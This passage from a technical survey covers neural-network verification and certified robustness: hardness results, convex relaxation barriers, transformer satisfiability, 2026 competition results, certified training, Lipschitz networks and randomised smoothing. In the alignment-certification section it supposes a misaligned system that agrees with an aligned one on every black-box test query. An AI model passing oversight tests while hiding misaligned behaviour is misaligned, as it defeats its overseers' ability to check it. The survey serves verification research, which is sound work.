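### Hard instances and easy ones

NP-completeness rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but it doesn't determine how hard any particular network is to verify. The 2026 verification competition tested this with SAT ReLU, a benchmark that turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, half of them solvable. The designer wanted to catch bugs in verifiers, since the right answers are known in advance. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right, although a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Two other tools found all 50 violations but could not prove any of the 50 true specifications. Another gave 14 wrong answers. The perfect scores show that a network built from an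 NP-complete problem can still be easy to verify, but they are weak evidence about the hardest cases, because random formulas with 100 variables are small by the standards of dedicated SAT programs.

The aircraft networks in *Reluplex*, which were not built from puzzles, were also far easier than the worst case. Each has 300 ReLUs, which can be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations. In the runs that finished, the search never went more than 69 splits deep. It proved one property on 42 networks with 23,940 splits in total, or about 570 per network.

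Hard instances occur in practice. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to favor provable bounds. About 5% of the 60,000 robustness questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. The program Relusplitter adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing its outputs, which makes the same specification harder to verify. Someone who wanted a network to resist verification could go further and build a difficult formula into it. A developer who controls training is in a much better position to verify a network than an inspector who must take it as given.

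### The convex relaxation barrier

A verifier can avoid the exponential search by computing a looser bound. Any relaxation that takes polynomial time must be loose on some networks, unless P = NP. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) investigates how loose the fast methods are on ordinary networks and whether better versions could close the gap to the exact answer.

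"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" (2019) showed that most of the fast verifiers then available were variants of one method, which encloses each nonlinear unit separately in a convex region. On ReLU networks, no variant can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation for every unit, with each unit's input range [l, u] made as narrow as that relaxation allows. α-CROWN, which appeared later, has the same limit unless it splits the problem into cases.

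They also proved that a seemingly stronger approach has the same limit. This approach keeps the true ReLUs but allows violations of the equations that connect one layer to the next. The verifier assigns a weight to each equation's violation and minimises the margin plus the weighted violations. The result is a valid lower bound for any choice of weights, and with the best weights it exactly equals the bound from the triangle program.

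To measure the limit, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program exactly, which meant solving separate linear programs for the hidden units. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, tested on MNIST digits. Each figure is a bound on the robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy.

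| Training | Largest change per pixel | Lower bound from attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Upper bound, triangle program | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained against attacks, the best possible triangle bound is only ten percentage points better than the fast one. It is still at least 27 points above the true error, which the exact solver showed is at most 34.37%. For the network trained for provable bounds, the same relaxation is off by less than three points. The exact solver also finished within its time limit on that network but not on the other two, although all three have 200 ReLUs. So the looseness of the relaxation and the time needed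 to compute the exact answer both depend heavily on the weights, which training can change.

A second experiment compared the largest change that could be certified with the smallest change at which an attack succeeded. On ten MNIST images, for networks trained either normally or against attacks, the attack needed a change 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one. The true threshold lies between the two, so weak attacks may explain part of the gap.

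The barrier applies to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of the single number it receives. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by using a tighter region for each unit, one that accounts for the separate values the unit adds together. Its fast algorithm gave better results than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. Other verifiers relax several units jointly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a network with a single hidden layer that joint relaxations bound exactly.

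With two or more inputs, joint relaxations have a barrier of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

When u₁ and u₂ are both positive, they add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. So the pair (u₁, u₂) can never be (1, 1), and the smallest possible y is 1. But the pair can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), and (1, 1) lies halfway between these points. Every convex region that contains both also contains (1, 1), where y would be 0. A verifier that encloses one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it encloses each layer as tightly as a convex region can. Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxations spanning any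 fixed number of layers have the same weakness.

Splitting the input set removes the error. If the verifier cuts the input square at x₂ = 0 and bounds each half separately, the best lower bound of this kind rises from 0 to 2/3. Cutting each half again, at the line where the smaller of u₁ and u₂ becomes positive, makes the bound exactly 1. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations become complete once the verifier divides the input set into suitable convex pieces, and that they need fewer pieces than the triangle relaxation does. Joint relaxations also become complete if a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLUs is added to the network without changing its outputs. These results are consistent with NP-completeness because the number of pieces, or the work of enclosing a whole layer exactly, can still grow exponentially.

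### Transformers

An image classifier takes a fixed number of values, whereas a transformer can in principle read text of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how this affects the task of deciding whether a transformer encoder accepts any string at all. An encoder reads a text and returns a result without writing more text. Their encoders return a single number and accept the text if that number is 1. Safety checks can take this form. For example, a verifier might look for a string that the encoder accepts even though it breaks a formatting rule.

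| Assumptions about the encoder and its input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Any length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens, with n in unary | NP-complete |
| At most n tokens, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, a fixed number of bits per value | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no program, however long it runs, gives the right answer for every encoder. The proof turns a tiling puzzle into an encoder, and no program can decide in general whether such puzzles have solutions. The proof assumes an idealised design in which attention goes only to the tokens with the highest score, a small ReLU network helps to compute those scores, and each token carries an exact record of its position, however long the text. Practical transformers usually spread some attention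 over every token and store each value in a fixed number of bits.

The two rows for limited length differ in how they measure the size of the problem. In unary, a limit of a million takes a million marks to write, so the question is as long as the strings it concerns, and checking a proposed string is fast relative to that length. In binary, the same limit takes only 20 digits, so a string that answers the question may be exponentially longer than the question itself. NEXPTIME is the class of problems that allow solutions of exponential length. The hardest problems in this class have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. For a particular model with a context window of a million tokens, however, the choice of notation makes no difference, because the set of possible texts is the same.

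Representing numbers with a fixed number of bits makes the problem decidable because the encoding of position must eventually repeat. A deployed language model uses fixed-width numbers and has a limited context window, so the undecidability theorems do not cover a single run of it, and exhaustive search would eventually answer any question about that run. Sälzer and colleagues also point out that their results concern methods that are both sound and complete. Existing tools for verifying transformers are incomplete, so the theorems do not apply to them.

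### Do these results make guarantees impossible?

Agarwal (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *No Certificate for Alignment*, arguing that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned over an open-ended set of inputs. Part of the argument rests on Rice's theorem, which holds that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have the property or none do). The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving something about a single program. *No Certificate for Alignment* itself begins with a sorting algorithm that is provably correct on every list, although Rice's theorem applies to sorting as much as to alignment. The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal concedes that it therefore does not cover language models with fixed context windows and finite precision, and relies on NP-hardness for them.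 As with ReLU networks, NP-hardness does not rule out incomplete proof methods or models that are easy to verify.

A different argument starts from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) consider a black-box verifier, which can run a model but not look inside it. They note that a sound black-box verifier needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. This is because if the verifier skips even one text, another model could give the same answers everywhere else and fail on that text, so the verifier could not safely return "proved". This is more restrictive than NP-completeness because it also rules out incomplete proofs.

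A verifier that can read the weights can sometimes handle an input set that is far too large to check one input at a time. For example, the slightly altered versions of a single photograph fill a box, which bound propagation handles as a single object. Agarwal and colleagues likewise conclude that verifying a language model requires an input set with a compact structure, such as all texts that follow a given pattern, so that a program need not list every text.

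The black-box argument is valid for an outside tester who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies. Such a tester can examine only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could agree with an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* applies this argument to all fast verifiers. Its example is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever x exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, which a finite set of queries may miss. But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The paper also claims that the barrier would remain even if P = NP, which cannot be right for ReLU networks with linear specifications, because a sound, complete and fast verifier would then exist for them.

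## What can be certified today, and what does it cost in accuracy?

NP-completeness does not determine how hard a particular network is to verify, so we have to run verifiers to learn what they can do. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools from 11 teams on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks of related problems. A tool typically had between 20 seconds and 20 minutes for each problem.

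The organisers divide a tool's points on each benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0, followed by a newcomer, Vibecheck, with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. A total near 2,400 means that a tool scored at or near the top on almost every benchmark, not that it solved almost every problem. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems (3,164), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations.

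Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It combines mostly familiar methods, including bound propagation, adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU. In the main track, the judges recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. Building a strong verifier apparently no longer takes years of specialist programming, at least once the methods are public. But the two leading tools got stuck on much the same benchmarks, so the remaining difficulty probably lies in the methods.

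Most violations in the competition were easy to find, but most proofs needed branch and bound or faster hardware. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, attacks the network and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, on a machine with no GPU. It found 1,007 violations, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

### What the verifiers solved

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. These are the winner's results on six of the benchmarks:

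| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
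| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |

In 2017, *Reluplex* timed out on some properties of the ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces.

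VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is about 10,000 times larger. Some of its 18 properties let the adversary change only one value in the photograph, and others all 150,528. When only one value may change, the input set is a line segment, and most of the network's ReLUs are likely to stay on or off along it. Eighteen proofs also do not give a certified accuracy, which would require testing many photographs at one fixed radius.

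The transformers have two or three layers and fewer than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties, even with the adversary limited to changing each input value by at most 1/255. The designers had simplified these networks to make them easier to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but this benchmark could hardly expose a false proof because the designers had removed nearly every image with a known violation.

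The text benchmark verifies a classifier with 128 ReLUs, not a language model. The classifier decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the benchmark describes each sentence with 30 of them. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points in the 30-dimensional space. The verifier then tried to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. It succeeded for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. A proof covers the generated rewordings, but a new one may fall outside the box. A violating point may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

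No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and all 36 results in the table are violations. These percentages measure the performance of the verifiers rather than the robustness of the networks. The transformer benchmark, for instance, excludes images that an attack could break and images that a simple bound could certify. Measuring how much of a network's behaviour can be certified requires running a verifier on a whole test set, and the results then depend mainly on how the network was trained.

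### Putting the bound into training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which is a number that grows as the answers get worse. For an image with a known label, let mᵢ be the correct label's score minus the score of wrong label i. The usual loss is

log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ))

Robust training aims to reduce the largest value this loss takes anywhere in the input set. Computing that value exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods minimise an approximation instead. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound, which is the loss at one bad input found by an attack. Certified training in its original form minimises an upper bound, obtained by using bound propagation to find a lower limit on each margin and putting these limits into the formula.

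Suppose there are two labels and the margin on the original photograph is 2. An attack reduces it to 0.5, and interval propagation guarantees only that it stays above −4. The ordinary loss is 0.13, the loss under attack is 0.47 and the interval loss is 4.02. The true worst-case loss lies between the last two. If it is close to 0.47, interval training mostly penalizes the network for margins that no allowed attack can produce.

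Training can reduce those imaginary failures by narrowing the intervals. Because the intervals do not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights, the easiest way to keep them narrow is to shrink the weights, but this also weakens the network's response to real differences between images. Researchers call this over-regularisation, meaning that training restricts the network to functions that are too simple for the task.

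Newer methods mix the two bounds. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w) × loss under attack + w × interval loss

With w = 0.01, the loss in the example is 0.51. This may be lower than the true worst-case loss, but training doesn't need a guaranteed bound because a verifier supplies the proofs afterward. The verifier's bounds are much tighter than interval bounds, so training only has to make the network simple enough for branch and bound to finish.

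In results that Melis and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 with input changes of up to 2/255, MTL-IBP improved ordinary accuracy from the 67.49% of pure interval training to 78.82%, and certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41%. They varied the weight w in their own method between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As w fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the network became too complicated to verify.

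Interval bounds work best in training, even though they are the loosest bounds in common use. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes their success to smoothness. With tighter relaxations, a small change in the weights can change the loss abruptly, which makes it hard for gradient-based training to improve the network. Even with intervals, training usually starts with no allowed changes to the input and gradually enlarges the set of allowed inputs.

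A second way to mix the bounds is to run interval propagation on only part of the input set. SABR uses an attack to find a bad input, then computes intervals for a small box around it. The smaller box gives narrower intervals, and its size replaces w as the setting that balances ordinary against certified accuracy.

The latest refinement is distillation, where a network learns to imitate a teacher trained only against attacks. Melis and colleagues train the student to give altered images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, while a separate interval term keeps the student's bounds small. De Palma's student instead imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Over six repetitions on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

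### Current certified accuracy

Ladner and colleagues tested six MTL-IBP-trained classifiers on 10,000 images each and left 2,994 of the 60,000 robustness questions unresolved. All changes to the images are measured in the L-infinity norm. "CNN-7" is a seven-layer convolutional network, the standard design in this research, and the wide version has more units in each layer.

| Images and largest change | Network | Ordinary | Certified | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
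|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Obtaining proofs against changes of eight brightness steps means accepting a network that misclassifies over 40% of unaltered images, and the proofs still cover only about a third of the test set.

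A better verifier could raise a network's certified accuracy only by resolving the remaining cases, so true robust accuracy is at most the certified accuracy plus the unresolved share. For the standard network at 8/255, true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. At 2/255, it could be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide network. The wide network may therefore be more robust at 2/255, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

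The competition used 60 problems from these networks, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. Checking whole test sets is also slow. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and did not change which networks had the best trade-offs.

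The distillation papers do not clearly improve on these figures. At 2/255, the best student in either paper has lower ordinary and certified accuracy than the standard network in the table. At 8/255, the student of Melis and colleagues has slightly higher certified accuracy, 35.84%, but lower ordinary accuracy, 53.69%. De Palma's 8/255 results have a margin of error of half a percentage point across repeated training runs, so the 0.35-point lead in certified accuracy could be due to chance.

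Published figures are probably somewhat too high as well. Kaulen and colleagues observe that researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose training settings. When Kaulen's team instead held out a fifth of the training images for this purpose, every set of trade-offs got worse, although training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. The team also searched settings for older methods more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, and found that plain interval training from 2018 was among the best methods for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when ordinary accuracy is the priority. Progress since 2018 has come mainly at smaller radii.

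### Networks with a built-in bound

Instead of computing a bound after training, a builder can choose layers that limit how fast the output can change. A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this turns into a certificate. Let F return a classifier's scores, and let the winning score lead the runner-up by M. If the input moves an L2 distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. The lead shrinks fastest when the winner falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, and even then it shrinks by at most √2·Lr. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

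r < M / (√2·L)

If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1 and its top score leads the runner-up by 0.7, no input change with a Euclidean norm below about 0.49 can alter the answer. The calculation takes one run of the network and no verifier.

The easy way to bound the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network without attention layers is to multiply the constants of its layers. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3 give a bound of 59,049, which makes the certified radius close to zero. Designers can avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. ReLU already has a constant of 1, and the weights can be orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

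Training would normally break this property at the first step, and researchers counter this in several ways. One is to add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which keeps the constant close to 1 but does not guarantee it. Another is to train an unconstrained square matrix θ and use the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. The result is orthogonal for any θ. For a two-by-two θ, it is a rotation by the difference between the two off-diagonal numbers. A third way is to change the training algorithm so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

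Certificates take little computation when a network's Lipschitz constant is 1, but their radii are near zero if the network's scores barely differ. Training therefore also has to increase the correct label's lead, for instance with a loss that reaches zero only when that label's score exceeds every other score by at least √2·Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the desired radius.

Transformers do not fit this scheme because attention multiplies together values computed from the input. A product changes faster as its factors grow, so no single constant L works for all inputs. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that do have such a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

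L2 certificates also give little protection against L-infinity changes. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, well beyond the radius of 0.49 in the example. Some designs limit the L-infinity distance directly, and SortNet performs best among them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 40.39%, well above that of any ReLU network in their comparison. Its ordinary accuracy is 54.84%, slightly below the 55.13% of the best ReLU network. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, about eight points below that of their own ReLU network.

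### Weaker networks or looser proofs?

The strongest networks trained only against attacks still classify about 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 after the best attacks tried. That is more than twice the certified accuracy of the ReLU networks above. The results of Melis and colleagues make it possible to split up the difference, because their teacher and student have the same architecture:

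| Network at 8/255 | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest networks, under attack | about 74% | |
| CNN-7 teacher, under attack | 41.99% | about 32 points |
| CNN-7 student, under attack | 36.69% | 5.3 points |
| CNN-7 student, certified | 35.84% | 0.85 points |

The largest drop occurs between the 74% networks and CNN-7, before any proof is required. The 74% networks are much bigger and were trained on many extra computer-generated images. Training for provable bounds lowers accuracy under attack by another five points and ordinary accuracy by nearly 20. Cases that neither the attack nor the verifier could settle account for less than one point. De Palma's networks show almost the same pattern, with 41.62% for the teacher under attack and 36.80% for the student.

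A perfect verifier would add almost nothing on the student network. But researchers use such networks largely because proofs are loose. Nobody can verify the biggest networks, which reach 74% accuracy under attack, so researchers train smaller ones to be easy to verify. An exact and fast verifier would let them certify the teacher at up to 41.99%, or the biggest networks at up to 74%. These figures are upper limits because a stronger attack might lower them.

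SortNet's result supports the view that the networks are the immediate problem. SortNet is a different kind of network from the student, and its certified accuracy of 40.39% is higher than the student's accuracy under attack. Better methods of proving robustness could not raise the student's certified accuracy to that level.

### Why the networks are weaker

One explanation is that the networks are too small or too restricted to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Larger networks clearly help in adversarial training, but the evidence in certified training is mixed. Widening CNN-7 raised certified accuracy by half a point on TinyImageNet and lowered it by nearly a point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where few cases were unresolved. Extra units give a network more ways to fit the data, but they also add terms to the interval calculations. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have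 a fundamental limitation at 8/255, since Lipschitz designs do better there. However, the limitation might be in what current training can find and verify rather than in what ReLU networks can compute.

Another explanation is a shortage of data. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a region around each image, so it probably needs more examples than an ordinary one. De Palma notes that generated images also improve Lipschitz networks. The strongest attack-trained networks differ from CNN-7 in both size and data, so we can't tell how much of the 32-point drop comes from each.

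The classes might also overlap. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 16/255 in every value, the image halfway between them lies within 8/255 of both. No classifier can then be robustly correct on both pictures, regardless of its size or training data. But unrelated photographs are seldom that close in all 3,072 values. If the 74% figure withstands stronger attacks, overlap and all other unavoidable causes account for at most 26 points of error on these test images.

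The handwritten digits in MNIST are easier to separate than the classes in CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (nearly ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius), the student of Melis and colleagues reaches 98.85% ordinary and 93.98% certified accuracy on MNIST. Its teacher reaches 99.43% ordinary accuracy and 93.83% under attack. The student is therefore certified on slightly more images than its teacher classifies correctly under attack, and its ordinary accuracy is only about half a point lower. The accuracy lost to certification depends heavily on the task, and can be close to zero when a network simple enough to verify also performs the task well.

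## Can random noise give guarantees for larger models?

The certified networks described so far are mostly small or specially built, because the proofs have to account for every layer. Instead of analysing an existing classifier (the base model), randomised smoothing uses it to build a new one, the smoothed policy. The smoothed policy adds random noise to the input many times, runs the base model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Its vote shares change only gradually as the input changes, even if the base model's answers change abruptly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a guarantee this gives. They used it to certify classifiers for full-size photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, which no other kind of certified defence could handle at the time.

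### From votes to a radius

The program adds an independent random number to each input value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the base model gives the most common answer, A, on a noisy copy, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed policy then answers A for every change to the input whose L2 length is below

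R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.9 and pB is at most 0.1, then R is at least 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from finding the base model that would lose the most votes for A when an adversary shifts the input by a distance r. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Copies on the side the cloud is leaving become rarer, and the proportional drop is greatest for those farthest out. The worst-case model therefore answers A only on that side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original input. When r reaches 0.64, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and A's share has fallen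 to one half.

In general, after the shift, A's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and, by the same reasoning, the runner-up's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A is certain to win as long as the first bound exceeds the second, and solving for r gives the formula.

This derivation holds for any base model, so the program doesn't need to inspect the internals of the one it uses. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because for any longer shift, some base model with the same two probabilities would produce a different winner in the vote.

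The earlier argument that a black-box verifier must try every input does not apply to the smoothed policy, because a single bad input has no effect on a vote over Gaussian noise. It still applies to the base model, so deploying that model without the vote gives no guarantee. The method also assumes that numerical noise can be added to the input, so text needs other random changes. A policy that acts repeatedly needs a certificate for the whole sequence.

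### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess which answer is most common, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower limit on pA is not above one half, the program abstains.

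The confidence level makes this certificate weaker than a deterministic proof. For each image, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the sampled noise was unrepresentative and the program returned too large a radius. Over 10,000 images, that allows for up to ten false certificates on average. However, Cohen and colleagues found that lowering the error rate hardly changed certified accuracy.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n), where α is the error rate. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 3.2σ. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies, so in practice a large radius requires more noise rather than more samples.

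An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies than a certificate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies and 110 seconds for a certificate. The program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An adversary can make it abstain more often, because a well-chosen change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie without changing the smoothed policy's true answer. Abstaining may be as bad as a wrong answer for a policy that has to act, such as one that steers a car.

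Seemingly harmless changes to how the votes are counted can invalidate the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the base model is unsure, and count only the rest. Its counterexample has a single input value and σ = 1. The filter discards copies between −1 and 1, and the base model answers 0 below this range and 1 above it. At the input −0.1, the answer 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which the formula converts to a radius of 0.19. But the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. The formula fails because the fraction of copies that pass the filter also changes as the input moves. If the discarded copies stay in the total, the two answers have probabilities of 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also tested a publicly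 released filter and found that the answer could change within the incorrectly computed radius.

### Using diffusion models to remove the noise

A smoothed policy is only as accurate as its base model is on noisy inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 hides most of the detail in a photograph, and an ordinary classifier performs poorly on the result. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base models on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. They trained no new models for their ImageNet results, and the two networks they used had 857 million parameters in total.

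A diffusion model is trained on blends of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where x is an image and a lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the blend by √a leaves the image plus noise with variance (1 − a)/a. The program chooses a so that this variance equals σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √a and uses the model to estimate the clean image. Generators normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gave more accurate classifications. They suggest that each extra step adds new noise, which destroys information about the original.

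At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, they certified 71.1% of images, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8%, compared with 67%. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested the same approach again with 10,000 copies per certificate:

| Images | σ | Unaltered | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
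| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.2σ. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy at smaller ones, so a single σ cannot do well at both. Published comparisons can hide this because researchers often report the best σ separately for each radius. Results also vary between laboratories. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% for their method without extra training, six points more than Sun and colleagues measured for it.

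One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but the radius formula assumes the same σ at the original and the altered input. Sun and colleagues proved that σ needs to be constant only within the certified radius. They use one smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice, and a second to classify the image with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error rates add up. On ImageNet this gave 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0, beating an earlier method of the same kind at the first two radii. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than both methods up to radius 1.5, so the benefit of choosing σ per image is that one policy covers a wider range of radii.

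### Cost and faster alternatives

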